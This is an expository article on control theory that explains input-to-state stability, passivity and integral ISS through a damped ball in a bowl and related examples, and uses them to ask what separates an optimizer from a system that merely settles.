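# Why damped passive systems are input-to-state stable, and what separates an optimizer from a system that merely settles

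## What are input-to-state stability, passivity and an optimizing system?

Input-to-state stability (ISS) is a concept from control theory, the study of how systems behave under outside influences. Roughly, a system is input-to-state stable if it returns to its target when left alone and, when disturbed, strays no further than a limit set by the size of the disturbances. Engineers use ISS when they design feedback for systems such as satellites and robot arms. It also bears on the more philosophical question of what makes something an optimizer. A natural first answer is that an optimizer keeps ending up at its target despite interference, and ISS is close to a mathematical version of that answer.

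A marble flicked up the side of a bowl rolls back and forth, rising less each time as friction drains its energy, until it comes to rest at the bottom. A room with a thermostat set to 20 °C also recovers from a disturbance. If someone opens a window for a minute, the temperature falls, the thermostat detects the drop and switches on the heater, and the room warms up again. The room has a regulator, a part that senses a variable and acts to hold it at a set value, whereas only gravity, the bowl's curved wall and friction bring the marble back.

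### Flint's optimizing systems

The marble counts as an optimizer under one well-known definition. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of configurations (the target set) from anywhere within a larger set (the basin of attraction), and that still tends towards the same target set if something perturbs it on the way. A ball and the valley it rolls in together meet this definition. The basin is every position in the valley, the target is the bottom, and the ball still ends up there if its position or velocity is changed while it rolls.

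The definition excludes some systems. If you move one ball on a busy billiard table, the balls come to rest in completely different places. A nudged satellite stays in its new orbit instead of returning to its old one. A capped bottle keeps its water molecules inside, but its "target" is no smaller than its basin, and a molecule placed outside does not end up inside.

Flint's term covers the whole system and does not require a separate part that does the optimizing. A program that computes the square root of two by repeated small corrections qualifies, because it will still converge to the right answer if someone overwrites its current guess mid-run. A tree also qualifies, as does a sealed building site with a crew, materials and a blueprint. Flint describes how such systems differ by degree along three dimensions. Robustness is the number and size of the perturbations a system can absorb.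 Duality is how clearly one can distinguish an engine of optimization from an object that it works on. Retargetability is how easily a microscopic change would give the system a different target. A ball in a valley scores low on all three, and it would stop rolling if it were turned into a cube. With the addition of a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the system can also cope with a barrier across the slope, but it gains a new weakness, since one flipped bit in the robot's memory might make the whole system fail.

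The thermostat also fits the definition, provided that the heater has fuel. Flint notes that people are happy to describe heat regulators as holding a temperature even though they will eventually break down, and suggests that one could stipulate an outside power source or a finite stretch of time.

Flint's perturbations, however, are changes of configuration, as when someone moves the marble and then lets go. Many disturbances persist. If a steady wind blows across the bowl, the marble comes to rest part of the way up the side and stays there as long as the wind lasts, so requiring it to converge to the bottom is too strict. Requiring convergence only after the wind drops is too weak, because this doesn't limit how far the marble may move in the meantime. We need a bound on the marble's distance from the bottom in terms of the size of the disturbance.

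### The ISS estimate

Some vocabulary first. The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the disturbances still to come, fixes how it will move. For the marble this means position and velocity; for a simple model of the room, temperature alone will do. Write x for the state, d(t) for the disturbance at time t, and x' for the rate at which x changes, so that the law of motion takes the form x' = f(x, d). An equilibrium is a state in which the undisturbed system stays put. One can choose coordinates so that the target equilibrium sits at x = 0, and then |x| is the distance from the target. (The target may also be a set of states. An ordinary on-off thermostat lets the temperature drift up and down within a narrow band, and the mathematicians Colonius and Kliemann accordingly define ISS for a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded, rather than for a point.)

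The equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable if, without disturbances, every trajectory converges to it and no trajectory that starts near it makes a large excursion on the way. Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, packs both requirements into one line:

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t).

β is a function of the starting distance and the time. It is zero when the starting distance is zero, grows with the starting distance, and shrinks to zero as time passes. Its value at time zero, β(|x(0)|, 0), is an upper bound on the excursion. This bound may be larger than the starting distance, because the state can move away from the target before it approaches it. For example, a marble released at rest from the side of a bowl picks up speed. Since speed is part of the state and the target is to lie still at the bottom, the marble's distance from the target can grow briefly before it shrinks.

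ISS adds a second term:

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(sup|d|).

Here sup|d| is the largest size the disturbance has reached so far. The function γ, called the gain, is continuous, zero at zero, strictly increasing and unbounded. A system is ISS if some β and some γ make the estimate true for every starting state and every bounded disturbance. In the lecture *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior* (2021), Sontag explains that the β term matters early on, and the overshoot depends on where the system started. Later β has faded, and the distance depends only on the size of the disturbance. When d is zero, the estimate reduces to global asymptotic stability.

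A one-line system shows the two terms at work. Picture the marble in thick honey, where inertia counts for almost nothing, and choose units so that its position obeys

x' = −x + d.

The solution is x(t) = e^(−t) x(0) plus an average-like integral of past disturbances in which older ones count for less, and from it one reads off

|x(t)| ≤ e^(−t) |x(0)| + sup|d|.

So β(r, t) = r e^(−t) and γ(r) = r. If the marble starts at distance 10 and is pushed with a constant force of 1, its position is 1 + 9e^(−t), which is about 1.06 after five units of time. The position approaches 1 and never returns to 0. ISS permits this because it limits the lasting error to what the gain allows, but doesn't require the error to vanish while the push continues.

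A system can be input-to-state stable even if its error is large. Sontag stresses in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* that the theory concerns whether gains exist, not their exact values. This is because whether a system counts as stable should not depend on the scale used to measure its state or inputs, and a nonlinear change of scale turns a linear gain into a nonlinear one. A marble in a bowl so shallow that a breath moves it a metre can therefore be input-to-state stable, as can a marble in a steep bowl.

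The definition is also demanding because it covers every starting point and every bounded disturbance. A real bowl has a rim, and a hard enough push sends the marble over it. Flint makes the same point about basins of attraction, which all have an outer edge. The marble is ISS without qualification only in an imaginary bowl whose wall rises forever. In a real bowl, the estimate holds only for starting points and pushes below some limit.

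Eduardo Sontag introduced ISS in 1989, and Grüne (2004), in *Quantitative Aspects of the Input–To–State–Stability Property*, counted it among the most influential ideas in the stability theory of nonlinear systems under perturbation. Sontag and Yuan Wang proved that ISS is equivalent to the combination of two simpler requirements, stability of the undisturbed equilibrium and an asymptotic gain. The asymptotic gain bounds the eventual distance from equilibrium by an amount that depends on the size of the disturbance but not on the starting point. Neither requirement includes a rate of settling, but together they imply the full ISS estimate, including its decay term β.

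### Why settling when left alone is not enough

One might hope that the γ term comes for free, so that any system which settles when left alone also holds its ground under bounded disturbances. For linear systems this is true. Their response to a disturbance simply adds to their response to the starting state, and one can compute both β and γ from the equations. For nonlinear systems it is false, and a very small example shows it. *Input-to-state stability of distributed parameter systems* (2023) uses

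x' = −x + xd.

Without disturbance this is x' = −x again, and the state decays to zero. But the disturbance now multiplies the state, so that x' = −(1 − d)x, and d changes the shape of the bowl instead of pushing the marble. The bowl is flat at d = 1 and upside down at d = 2, where x' = x and any nonzero state grows like e^t. No gain γ can satisfy the estimate, because γ(2) is a fixed number and the state grows without bound.

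The system still meets an ISS estimate as long as the disturbance stays small enough. It also has a weaker property, integral input-to-state stability (iISS), which bounds the state using the accumulated size of the disturbance over time instead of its peak. If d equals 2 for three units of time and then drops to zero, the state grows by a factor of e³, about twenty, and then decays to zero. If d stayed at 2 forever, the state would grow without bound.

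Sontag's own example, x' = −x + (x² + 1)d, behaves worse, although it also reduces to x' = −x without a disturbance. If the state starts at √2 and the disturbance is d(t) = 1/√(2t + 2), which begins at about 0.71 and decays to zero, then the state is x(t) = √(2t + 2), which grows to infinity. A constant disturbance of 1 sends the state to infinity in finite time.

This equation arises in an ordinary engineering problem, where an engineer has to stabilize x' = x + (x² + 1)u by choosing the control u. The obvious choice, u = −2x/(x² + 1), cancels the factor x² + 1 and leaves x' = −x. If a disturbance d is then added to the control, the result is the system that blows up. Subtracting a further x from the control law gives x' = −2x − x³ + (x² + 1)d, which is ISS because the cubic term outgrows the disturbance term at large distances. A system with a regulator can therefore fail to be ISS because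 its control law was poorly chosen, and a system without a regulator can still be ISS.

### Storage, supply and passivity

Energy offers another way to limit what a disturbance can do. The control theorist Jan Willems worked out a general theory of this kind of bookkeeping in 1972 and restated it in *Dissipative Dynamical Systems* (2007). Willems starts from the difference between closed systems, which run on their internal dynamics alone, and open ones, on which the surroundings act through inputs and which respond through outputs. Two functions describe the exchange. The supply rate s is computed from the inputs and outputs, and gives the rate at which some quantity may flow in from outside. The storage function V depends on the state and plays the part of the amount stored. A system is dissipative with respect to s if there is a non-negative V such that, over any interval from t₁ to t₂,

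V(x(t₂)) − V(x(t₁)) ≤ ∫ s dt.

In words, storage never grows by more than the supply. Whatever came in and did not go into storage, the system dissipated.

The quantity need not be mechanical energy. For a vessel that exchanges heat with its surroundings, Willems takes the heat flow as supply and the temperature as storage. The requirement that V be non-negative matters because it limits how much can be drawn from the store. A planet orbiting the sun has no such limit, because its potential energy has no lowest value, and Willems uses a separate, weaker term for cases like that.

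Passivity is dissipativity with one particular supply rate, input times output. If the input is a force and the output is the velocity of the point where the force acts, their product is mechanical power. Near the bottom of a round bowl the marble moves like a mass m on a spring of stiffness k with friction b. Write q for its position and v for its velocity. The law of motion is

m v' = −kq − bv + d,

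and the energy V = ½mv² + ½kq² changes at the rate

V' = dv − bv².

The term dv is the power the disturbance delivers, and bv² is the rate at which friction turns energy into heat. Since bv² is never negative, V' ≤ dv, so the system is passive.

The disturbance port is the place where the disturbance pushes on the system, and energy can pass through it either way. A hand puts energy in when it pushes along with the motion and takes energy out when it resists the motion. In *Introduction to Passivity-based Control*, Borja and Ortega (2026) derive from the inequality that nobody can extract more energy from a passive system than it initially stored plus what they put in. If the spring starts with 5 joules, the hand can gain at most 5 joules net, however it moves. A system that is not passive at the port is active there, which means one can draw more energy from it than it initially stored plus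 what it received.

Willems also shows that one can define dissipativity without referring to the system's internals. A system is dissipative if, along any trajectory and from any starting time, the net amount that flows out stays below some bound. Passivity therefore depends only on what flows through the port, so two very different mechanisms can both be passive.

Passivity alone does not make a system settle. If b = 0 in the equation above, then V' = dv exactly, so the system is still passive, but it swings forever after a single push. To be ISS, a passive system also needs the right kind of losses.

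### A condition that proves ISS

Finding β and γ directly means solving the equations of motion, which is seldom possible. A function of the state can do the work instead. Suppose that W(x) is zero at the target and positive everywhere else (positive definite), that it grows without limit as |x| does (radially unbounded), and that along every motion of the system

W' ≤ −α(|x|) + σ(|d|),

where α and σ are, like γ, continuous, zero at zero, strictly increasing and unbounded. Then the system is ISS.

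Suppose the disturbance never exceeds D. Wherever α(|x|) is at least 2σ(D), the loss outweighs the gain and W falls at a rate of at least ½α(|x|). W cannot fall forever, so the state must eventually enter the region nearer the target, where α(|x|) < 2σ(D). The state may leave that region again, but W falls whenever it is outside, so W can never climb above its maximum over that region. Because W grows without limit as |x| grows, this bound on W also bounds |x|, and the bound on |x| depends only on D.

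For the marble in honey, let W = ½x². Then W' = −x² + xd ≤ −½x² + ½d² = −W + ½d². In the long run W cannot stay above ½D², so |x| ends up no larger than D. This is a gain of 1, as in the explicit solution.

It is essential that α be unbounded. The system x' = −x + xd, which is not ISS, comes with the function W = ln(1 + x²), and this satisfies

W' ≤ −2x²/(1 + x²) + 2|d|.

The only problem is that the loss term never exceeds 2, however far out the state is. When |d| is greater than 1, the value at which the bowl goes flat, the supply can exceed the loss at every distance.

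The inequality for W has the same form as Willems's, with σ(|d|) − α(|x|) as the supply rate, so ISS is a kind of dissipativity. Passivity requires only that the loss not be negative, whereas the condition for ISS requires a loss that grows with the distance from the target. The marble's energy does not meet this condition, because at the top of each swing the marble is momentarily still and friction removes no energy, however high up the wall the marble is. A modified energy function does, and one can use it to prove that a ball in a suitably steep bowl with friction is ISS.

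The room also passes. If heat leaks out in proportion to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and the heater works harder the colder the room gets, then W = ½x² works again, where x is the deviation from the temperature at which the room settles. But the room would also pass with the heater unplugged, because the leak alone is enough. The only change is that the room would settle at the outdoor temperature.

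*Defining optimization* discusses such cases under the heading "Attractors as boring optimization" and says that most people care about optimization because it is in some way unusual, surprising or impressive. A marble at the bottom of a bowl is none of these. If it still passes the test, what does the test fail to measure?

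## Why is a ball in a bowl with friction input-to-state stable?

Let x now stand for the ball's horizontal displacement from the bottom of the bowl, v = x' for its velocity, m for its mass and c for the strength of the friction. U(x) is the ball's potential energy, with U(0) = 0, so the bowl pushes the ball with a force −U'(x). Newton's second law gives

m x'' + c x' + U'(x) = d.

The state of the system is the pair (x, v), and the target is (0, 0).

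Josz and Li (2024), in *Singular perturbation in heavy ball dynamics*, interpret the undisturbed equation as a ball rolling on a surface under gravity and friction. The equation has also been used for optimization. Polyak introduced this "heavy ball" method in 1964 to make iterative calculations converge faster, according to Isneri, Santiago and da Silva (2025) in *Asymptotic behavior for a class of damped second-order gradient systems*. The ball's height represents the function to minimize, and the ball rolls towards a minimum.

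The equation only approximates the motion of a real ball. *Global existence of a heavy ball model with a varying nonnegative friction* (2018) derives it from Newton's law, assuming that the slope is gentle and that the ball's vertical acceleration as it follows the curve is small compared with gravity. Neither assumption holds high up a steep wall. The proof below covers displacements of any size, so it is strictly a theorem about a mass on a spring, and it applies to a ball only near the bottom of its bowl.

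### The energy balance

The ball's energy is E = ½mv² + U(x), kinetic plus potential. Its rate of change is mvv' + U'(x)v, and the law of motion says that mv' = −cv − U'(x) + d. After substitution the two terms containing U' cancel, which leaves

E' = −cv² + vd.

As in the round bowl, −cv² is the loss to friction and vd is the power the disturbance delivers. The bowl's shape doesn't appear because the bowl only converts kinetic energy into potential energy and back.

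This makes the ball passive, but it doesn't bound the displacement. If the push never exceeds D, the right-hand side is at most D²/(4c), which it reaches at the speed D/(2c). So the balance guarantees only that E(t) ≤ E(0) + D²t/(4c), and this bound grows for as long as the push lasts. No other argument from the balance alone could bound the displacement, because a puck on a flat floor obeys the same balance, and a constant push moves the puck arbitrarily far.

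The problem is again the top of each swing, where v = 0 and so E' = 0. For an undisturbed ball, the standard solution is LaSalle's invariance principle, which Borja (2026) points to in *Passivity-Based Nonlinear Control*. To apply it, we find where the system could remain without losing any energy. The ball loses none only while v = 0, and it cannot keep v = 0 on the wall because the bowl immediately sets it moving, so it can remain only at the bottom. This shows that the ball settles, but not how far a lasting disturbance can move it.

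### A function that keeps falling

The repair is to add two terms to the energy:

W = E + εmxv + ½εcx², with 0 < ε < c/m.

The product xv is positive while the ball moves away from the bottom and negative while it comes back. At the top of a swing, xv changes from positive to negative, so it is decreasing at the moment when the rate of change of E is zero.

To find W', differentiate the new terms. The first gives εmv² + εx(mv'), and by the law of motion this equals

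εmv² − εcxv − εxU'(x) + εxd.

The second gives εcxv, which cancels the −εcxv (that is the only reason for including it). Adding E' yields

W' = −(c − εm)v² − εxU'(x) + (v + εx)d.

W now has two sources of loss. One depends on speed, as before, but the εmv² term reduces it, so ε must stay below c/m to keep this loss positive. The other depends on displacement and is positive wherever the restoring force points to the bottom. Without a disturbance, W therefore falls everywhere except at the target.

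A function with this property is a strict Lyapunov function. Isneri and colleagues use one for the undisturbed ball that equals 2W when m = 1 and ε = c/2. They observe that the energy is also a Lyapunov function, but not a strict one, and that the improved function no longer has a direct mechanical interpretation. W is a mathematical tool, not a quantity physically stored in the system, and one could define such a function for any damped spring.

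### From W to input-to-state stability

W also has to measure distance from the target. Completing the square gives

W = ½m(v + εx)² + ½ε(c − εm)x² + U(x).

If the force always points toward the bottom, U is positive everywhere else. So W is zero only at the target, and it grows without limit as x or v does.

What remains is to show that the losses outweigh the disturbance once the state is far enough out. The disturbance enters W' through vd and εxd. For the first, the elementary inequality 2ab ≤ a² + b² gives

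vd ≤ ½(c − εm)v² + d²/(2(c − εm)),

so half of the speed loss pays for it, apart from a remainder that depends only on d.

For εxd, let R(|d|) be the largest distance from the bottom at which the restoring force is no stronger than 2|d|. There is such a distance for every size of disturbance, because the force grows without bound. Beyond R the force exceeds 2|d|, so ε|x||d| is less than half of the loss εxU'(x). Within R, ε|x||d| is at most εR(|d|)|d|. Either way,

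εxd ≤ ½εxU'(x) + εR(|d|)|d|.

Putting the two together,

W' ≤ −½(c − εm)v² − ½εxU'(x) + d²/(2(c − εm)) + εR(|d|)|d|.

The first two terms are a loss that is zero only at the target and grows without limit in every direction. The last two depend only on the disturbance and are zero when it is zero. Together they give the ISS condition stated earlier, W' ≤ −α(|state|) + σ(|d|), so the ball is input-to-state stable.

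Friction allows ε to be positive. A force that points to the bottom makes the displacement loss positive. A force that grows without bound makes R finite for every disturbance. Without that growth, a strong enough push might drive the ball outwards forever. The next section deals with such bowls and with dampers that are too weak. The assumptions also allow bowls that aren't round, such as U = ¼x⁴, which has a restoring force of x³. In that bowl, a constant push of 8 holds the ball at distance 2, and a push of 64 holds it at only twice that distance.

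Sontag and Wang proved that every input-to-state stable system has a W, but it can be hard to find. For robot arms, whose inertia changes as the joints bend, Nunes, Hsu and Lizarralde (2008), in *Arbitrarily small damping allows global output feedback tracking*, also added a small product of displacement and velocity to the energy, but divided the product by a factor that keeps it from growing too fast at large displacements. They proved ISS for arms that hold a set position, however small the natural friction in the joints. The proof works even though motors supply the restoring force.

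We can also keep the plain energy and add a separate argument. A review of *Input-to-state stability of PD-controlled robotic systems* describes a theorem in which the energy loss need only depend on some output of the system, provided the output gives enough information about the state. Here the output is velocity. If both the push and the velocity stay small, the ball is hardly accelerating, so the restoring force must also be small and the ball must be near the bottom. The theorem turns this reasoning into a neat proof of ISS, but the explicit W has the advantage that we can calculate with it.

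### A spring and damper in numbers

Take m = c = 1 and U = ½kx² with k = 1, which is a round bowl or an ordinary spring, and choose ε = ½. Then

W = ½v² + ½xv + ¾x²,

W' = −½v² − ½x² + (v + ½x)d.

If the ball starts from rest at x = 1 with no disturbance, then initially E' = 0, but W = ¾ and is already falling at a rate of ½.

Now let the disturbance be anything that never exceeds D, and write r = √(x² + v²) for the distance of the whole state from the target. The disturbance term is at most (√5/2)rD, so

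W' ≤ −½r(r − √5 D),

and W falls whenever r is greater than √5 D, about 2.24 D. That doesn't mean r ends up below 2.24 D. The curves of constant W are tilted ellipses, and W lies between 0.345r² and 0.905r², so a state can move outwards along an ellipse without any increase in W. In the long run W is at most 0.905 × 5D² = 4.52D², and the farthest point of that ellipse is at r = 3.62 D. With the decay included, the full estimate is

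r(t) ≤ 1.62 e^(−0.276t) r(0) + 3.62 D.

So β(r, t) = 1.62 r e^(−0.276t), and the gain is 3.62.

The bound of 3.62 D applies to displacement and velocity together. The same W gives a tighter bound on displacement alone. W is at least ⅝x² at any velocity, so in the long run |x| is at most √(4.52/0.625) D, or 2.69 D.

A constant push of D eventually holds the ball at x = D, the static deflection, where the spring pushes back equally hard. A push that changes direction at the right moments can move the ball farther, and for a linear system we can calculate exactly how much farther.

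The calculation uses the impulse response h(t), the displacement at time t after a single kick of unit strength. Any push is a succession of small kicks, and their effects add up because the system is linear. A kick a time s ago contributes h(s) times its strength to the present displacement. The ball swings back and forth, so h changes sign, and the contributions from a constant push partly cancel. The worst push of size D has the same sign a time s ago as h(s), for every s. This makes all the contributions positive, and the displacement approaches D times the total area between h and the time axis. *The ℓ∞ induced norm* (2008) gives a short proof of the corresponding rule for systems that move in discrete steps.

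Andrievsky, in *Computation of the Excitability Index for Linear Oscillators*, found the same worst case from another direction. The force that drives a damped oscillator hardest always pushes the way the oscillator is moving, at full strength, and reverses whenever it turns round. The resulting amplitude A takes only a few lines to work out. Suppose the ball is momentarily at rest at −A when the push switches to +D. The push moves the point of balance to +D, a distance A + D away. The ball swings towards it and overshoots by a fraction σ of that distance, where friction fixes σ. If the swing repeats, the ball must stop at +A, so

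A = D + σ(A + D), and hence A = D(1 + σ)/(1 − σ).

For this spring and damper, σ = e^(−π/√3) = 0.163 and A = 1.39 D. The bound from W was nearly twice as large. It also understates the speed of recovery, since the undisturbed oscillations shrink like e^(−0.5t). The looseness of the bound doesn't affect whether the ball is ISS.

### What friction contributes

The damping ratio, c/(2√(km)), describes the friction in a spring system. At a ratio of 1, a displaced ball returns to the bottom without swinging past it. The example above has a ratio of 0.5. Cutting its friction to a tenth of the original value, c = 0.1, lowers the ratio to 0.05 and raises the overshoot fraction σ to 0.854. The ball's swings then shrink so slowly that the effects of well-timed pushes add up.

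| Long-run limit on displacement | Damping ratio 0.5 | Damping ratio 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant push D, once the ball has settled | D | D |
| Sine-wave push of peak D, at the worst frequency | 1.15 D | 10.0 D |
| Worst push of any shape, never above D | 1.39 D | 12.74 D |
| Bound from W, with ε = c/2 | 2.69 D | 20.5 D |

The first row depends only on the stiffness of the spring, not on friction. Friction limits how much energy accumulates from one swing to the next. When friction is slight, the worst-case displacement is close to 4√(km)/(πc) times the static deflection, so halving the friction roughly doubles the displacement. The gain grows without limit as c approaches zero, and at c = 0 the ball isn't ISS.

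Raising the damping ratio above 1 slows the ball down but doesn't keep it any closer to the bottom. At ratios of 1 or more, the impulse response never changes sign, so a constant push is the worst case, and the largest displacement from rest is D.

In a real bowl, these figures determine whether the ball stays in. Suppose the rim is at distance 1 and the wall acts like the spring all the way up. A push that builds up slowly must reach a strength of 1 to bring the ball to the rim. A push timed to the ball's motion needs a little over 0.72 when the damping ratio is 0.5, and 0.08 is enough when the ratio is 0.05.

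### Where the restoring energy comes from

Something has to do the work of bringing the ball back. The energy balance, added up over time, shows what it is:

E(t) = E(0) + (work done by the disturbance) − (heat from friction).

All the energy the ball has for its return was either there at the start or came in through the disturbance port.

In the spring example, a constant push D moves a ball from rest to x = D, where it settles, and does D × D = D² of work. Half of this work is stored in the raised ball, and friction turns the other half into heat, whatever the value of c. When the push stops, the stored ½D² drives the ball back down, and friction turns that energy into heat as well.

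This also explains how the ball's return can match the disturbance even though nothing measures the disturbance. A push twice as strong moves the ball twice as far, where the restoring force is twice as large and the stored energy is four times as large. A motor programmed to exert the force −U'(x) would move the ball in the same way, though it might draw the energy from a battery.

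## Which passive systems are not input-to-state stable?

Unlike the ball, some dissipative systems are not input-to-state stable (ISS). Willems' definition of "dissipative" includes even systems that lose no energy, whereas ISS requires losses that outgrow the disturbance far from the target. The systems in the next two sections are all passive, but each lacks one ingredient of the proof for the ball.

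### Systems that do not settle

Take away the friction first. A unit mass on a unit spring, pushed by cos t, obeys

x'' + x = cos t,

and if it starts from rest at the bottom, x(t) = (t/2) sin t. The push never exceeds 1, but after 100 units of time the swings reach about 50, and they go on growing. The push keeps time with the spring, so it delivers energy on every swing, and nothing removes that energy. A push a hundred times weaker only takes a hundred times as long to produce the same swings.

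If the puck has friction but slides on a flat floor instead of in a bowl, a constant push D brings its speed to D/c, and it drifts forever. Its velocity alone is input-to-state stable, but its position is not, because friction stops the puck wherever it is and no force brings it back.

A ball rolling with friction in a rimmed bowl has a restoring force only inside the rim. For example, the potential U = x²e^(−x²) rises to a rim at distance 1 and slopes down beyond it, so a ball released outside the rim rolls away. The wall's maximum slope is 0.59, so a steady outward push stronger than that moves the ball over the rim whatever the friction, and the ball doesn't return when the push ends.

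Near the bottom, the ISS estimate still holds for small pushes. Chaillet, Angeli and Ito (2014), in *Combining iISS and ISS With Respect to Small Inputs*, point out that this local property is equivalent to asymptotic stability of the undisturbed equilibrium, so it is of little use unless one can also estimate how far from the bottom the ball may start and how hard it may be pushed.

These three systems are not input-to-state stable because, even without a disturbance, none returns to its target from every starting state. This is the only way a linear system can fail, as Dashkovskiy notes in the lecture *Introduction to input-to-state stability* (2025), but a nonlinear system can fail in other ways.

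### Systems that settle but still give way

Let U = √(1+x²) − 1. This bowl is round at the bottom and nearly straight further out. Its sides rise without limit, and a ball rolling in it with friction always settles at the bottom when left alone. But the magnitude of the restoring force, x/√(1+x²), is always less than 1.

A constant push D below 1 holds the ball at D/√(1−D²), which is 0.75 for a push of 0.6 and already 7.0 for a push of 0.99. At D = 1 the ball has no resting place and keeps moving outwards, its distance growing roughly as the cube root of time. Above 1 it climbs the ramp at a speed that approaches (D − 1)/c. The height of the bowl doesn't stop the ball, because the push supplies the energy to lift it.

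A damper can be too weak in a similar way. Put the unit mass back on its spring and attach a damper whose force, v/√(1+v²), never reaches 1. Constant pushes are now harmless, since the spring eventually balances any of them. The dangerous push has strength D and always acts in the direction of motion. If one half-swing takes the mass from a distance A on one side to A' on the other, it covers A + A', and the push supplies D units of energy per unit of distance while the damper removes less than 1. Hence

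½A'² − ½A² ≥ (D − 1)(A + A'), and so A' ≥ A + 2(D − 1).

With D = 1.5, every half-swing carries the mass at least one unit further out than the last.

### What passivity does guarantee

The standard theorem about passive systems that settle starts from output strict passivity. For an output y, this requires a storage function with

V' ≤ yd − δy² for some δ > 0.

The ball with ordinary viscous friction satisfies the inequality with y = v and δ = c. If the ball starts from rest at the bottom, the integral of its squared velocity is therefore at most 1/c² times the integral of the squared push. The puck satisfies the same inequality, so the inequality cannot bound the position. In *A notion of passivity gain and a generalization of the "secant condition"*, Sontag therefore uses further assumptions, such as detectability, to conclude from well-behaved outputs that the internal state converges.

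The usual assumption is zero-state detectability, which means that if the disturbance is zero and the output stays at zero for all time, the state must tend to the target. A ball in a bowl with one rest point has this property because it cannot stay still on the wall, but the puck does not. The theorem is that a system is globally asymptotically stable when nothing disturbs it if it is output strictly passive and zero-state detectable, with a storage function that is positive definite and radially unbounded.

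The ball in the ramp-like bowl meets every one of these hypotheses, so they cannot be enough for ISS. Zero-state detectability concerns only an output that is exactly zero, and for ISS we need something that still holds when the output is merely small:

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ₁(sup|d|) + γ₂(sup|y|).

A bounded push and a bounded velocity must together imply a bounded displacement. Every ISS system has this property, because its state satisfies the bound even without the last term. The ramp-like bowl lacks it, since under a steady push of 1.5 the velocity stays bounded while the displacement grows without limit. The spring with the weak damper has the property but isn't output strictly passive, because at high speed its losses grow only in proportion to v, not v². The ball in the previous section avoided both problems because it had viscous friction and a restoring force that grows without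 bound.

### Integral input-to-state stability

The ramp-like bowl still resists disturbances that don't last. This is integral input-to-state stability, and in full the estimate is

α(|x(t)|) ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + ∫₀ᵗ σ(|d(s)|) ds,

where α and σ are functions of the same kind as the gain γ.

In 2000 David Angeli, Eduardo Sontag and Yuan Wang proved a theorem that makes the property easy to check. A system is iISS exactly when two things are true. The undisturbed system is globally asymptotically stable, and there is a smooth, positive definite and radially unbounded V with

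V' ≤ σ(|d|).

V doesn't have to fall when the system is undisturbed. It only has to grow no faster than the disturbance permits.

Neither condition implies the other. The frictionless spring satisfies the second, since V = √(1+2E) − 1 never grows faster than |d|, but the spring never settles. Sontag's example x' = −x + (x² + 1)d settles when left alone but can reach infinity in finite time, which would be impossible if such a V existed.

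Angeli, Sontag and Wang, in *Further Equivalences and Semiglobal Versions of Integral Input to State Stability*, prove a closely related result by adding two functions. Stability without input yields a function that falls everywhere except at the target, apart from a term due to the disturbance, though it may level off far out and so fail to measure distance there. A function like V does measure distance but need not fall. Their sum does both, and satisfies

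V' ≤ −ρ(|x|) + σ(|d|)

with ρ positive away from zero. ISS requires the same inequality with a ρ that grows without bound. For iISS, ρ may level off or even fade to nothing at large distances.

For the ball, the energy will serve as V, because the energy balance of the previous section implies

E' ≤ d²/(4c).

If the bowl is infinitely high, E is radially unbounded. If the bowl also has only one rest point, the undisturbed ball settles there, by the LaSalle argument. A viscously damped ball in such a bowl is therefore iISS, however gently the bowl rises. The inequality bounds the ball's displacement under a push that ends, but not under a lasting one.

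In the ramp-like bowl with m = c = 1, for instance, a push of 2 that lasts for three units of time adds at most 3 to the energy, so a ball that starts at rest at the bottom never gets further than √15 (about 3.9) from it and eventually rolls back. If the same push never stopped, the ball's distance from the bottom would grow without bound.

Infinite height is convenient here but not essential, although the bowl cannot have a rim with lower ground beyond it. If the wall slopes down towards the bottom everywhere, we can replace E with ln(1+W), where W is the modified energy from the previous section. This function is radially unbounded even for a bowl of finite height, and its derivative is a loss term plus at most |d|/√(2m).

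### How large a push is safe?

An iISS system may tolerate no lasting push at all. Chaillet and colleagues give the example

x' = −x/(1+x²) + d,

which is the marble in honey in the bowl U = ½ln(1+x²). The bowl is infinitely high, but its slope fades with distance. Under a constant push of 0.1, a marble that starts within 9.9 of the bottom settles at about 0.10, and a marble that starts further out never comes back. A smaller push only moves the critical distance outwards. Even a push that dies away can carry the marble off: a marble at distance 1 moves out as √(1+2t) under a suitable push that begins at 1.5 and decays to zero.

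To exclude such cases, Chaillet and colleagues define strong iISS. A system is strongly iISS if it is iISS and there is a threshold R such that it satisfies the ISS estimate from every starting state whenever the disturbance stays below R. Such a system returns to its target if the disturbance fades to zero.

Chaillet and colleagues prove that a system is strongly iISS if the loss ρ does not fade at large distances. The limiting value of the loss sets a threshold for the disturbance. For the system x' = −x + xd from the first section, this threshold is 1, the disturbance at which the bowl goes flat. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because they also give a strongly iISS system for which no function with such a loss exists.

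The ball in the ramp-like bowl is also strongly iISS. Far from the bottom, the displacement loss in W is close to ε|x|, and a push of size D can offset at most εD|x|. The loss is larger for every D below 1, so any threshold below 1 works.

| Passive system | Left alone | A disturbance that carries it away | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring without friction | Swings for ever | cos t at any strength | None of these |
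| Puck with friction, no bowl | Stops anywhere | Any constant push | None of these |
| Ball in a bowl with a rim | Settles from some starts | Constant push above 0.59 | Local ISS |
| Ball in the bowl ½ln(1+x²) | Settles | Any constant push, from far enough out | iISS |
| Ball in the bowl √(1+x²) − 1 | Settles | Constant push of 1 or more | Strong iISS |
| Spring with damper force below 1 | Settles | Push above 1, always along the motion | Strong iISS |
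| Spring with viscous damper | Settles | No bounded push | ISS |

### Several valleys

So far each target has been a single point. Let U = ¼(x² − 1)², which has valleys at −1 and 1 and a ridge at 0. With friction, a ball ends up in one of the valleys or, in rare cases, balances on the ridge. A steady rightward push of more than 0.385 removes the resting place on the left, so a ball there crosses to the right-hand valley and stays there after the push ends. The system can't be ISS relative to either valley, since a passing disturbance can permanently change where the ball ends up.

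The whole interval from −1 to 1 can serve as the target, at least for the version in honey, x' = x − x³ + d. But Angeli and Efimov (2015), in *Characterizations of Input-to-State Stability for Systems With Multiple Invariant Sets*, object that this gives only a rough idea of where the state ends up, especially when the disturbance is small. Their target is the three rest points {−1, 0, 1}, including the unstable one, and they measure distance to the nearest of them.

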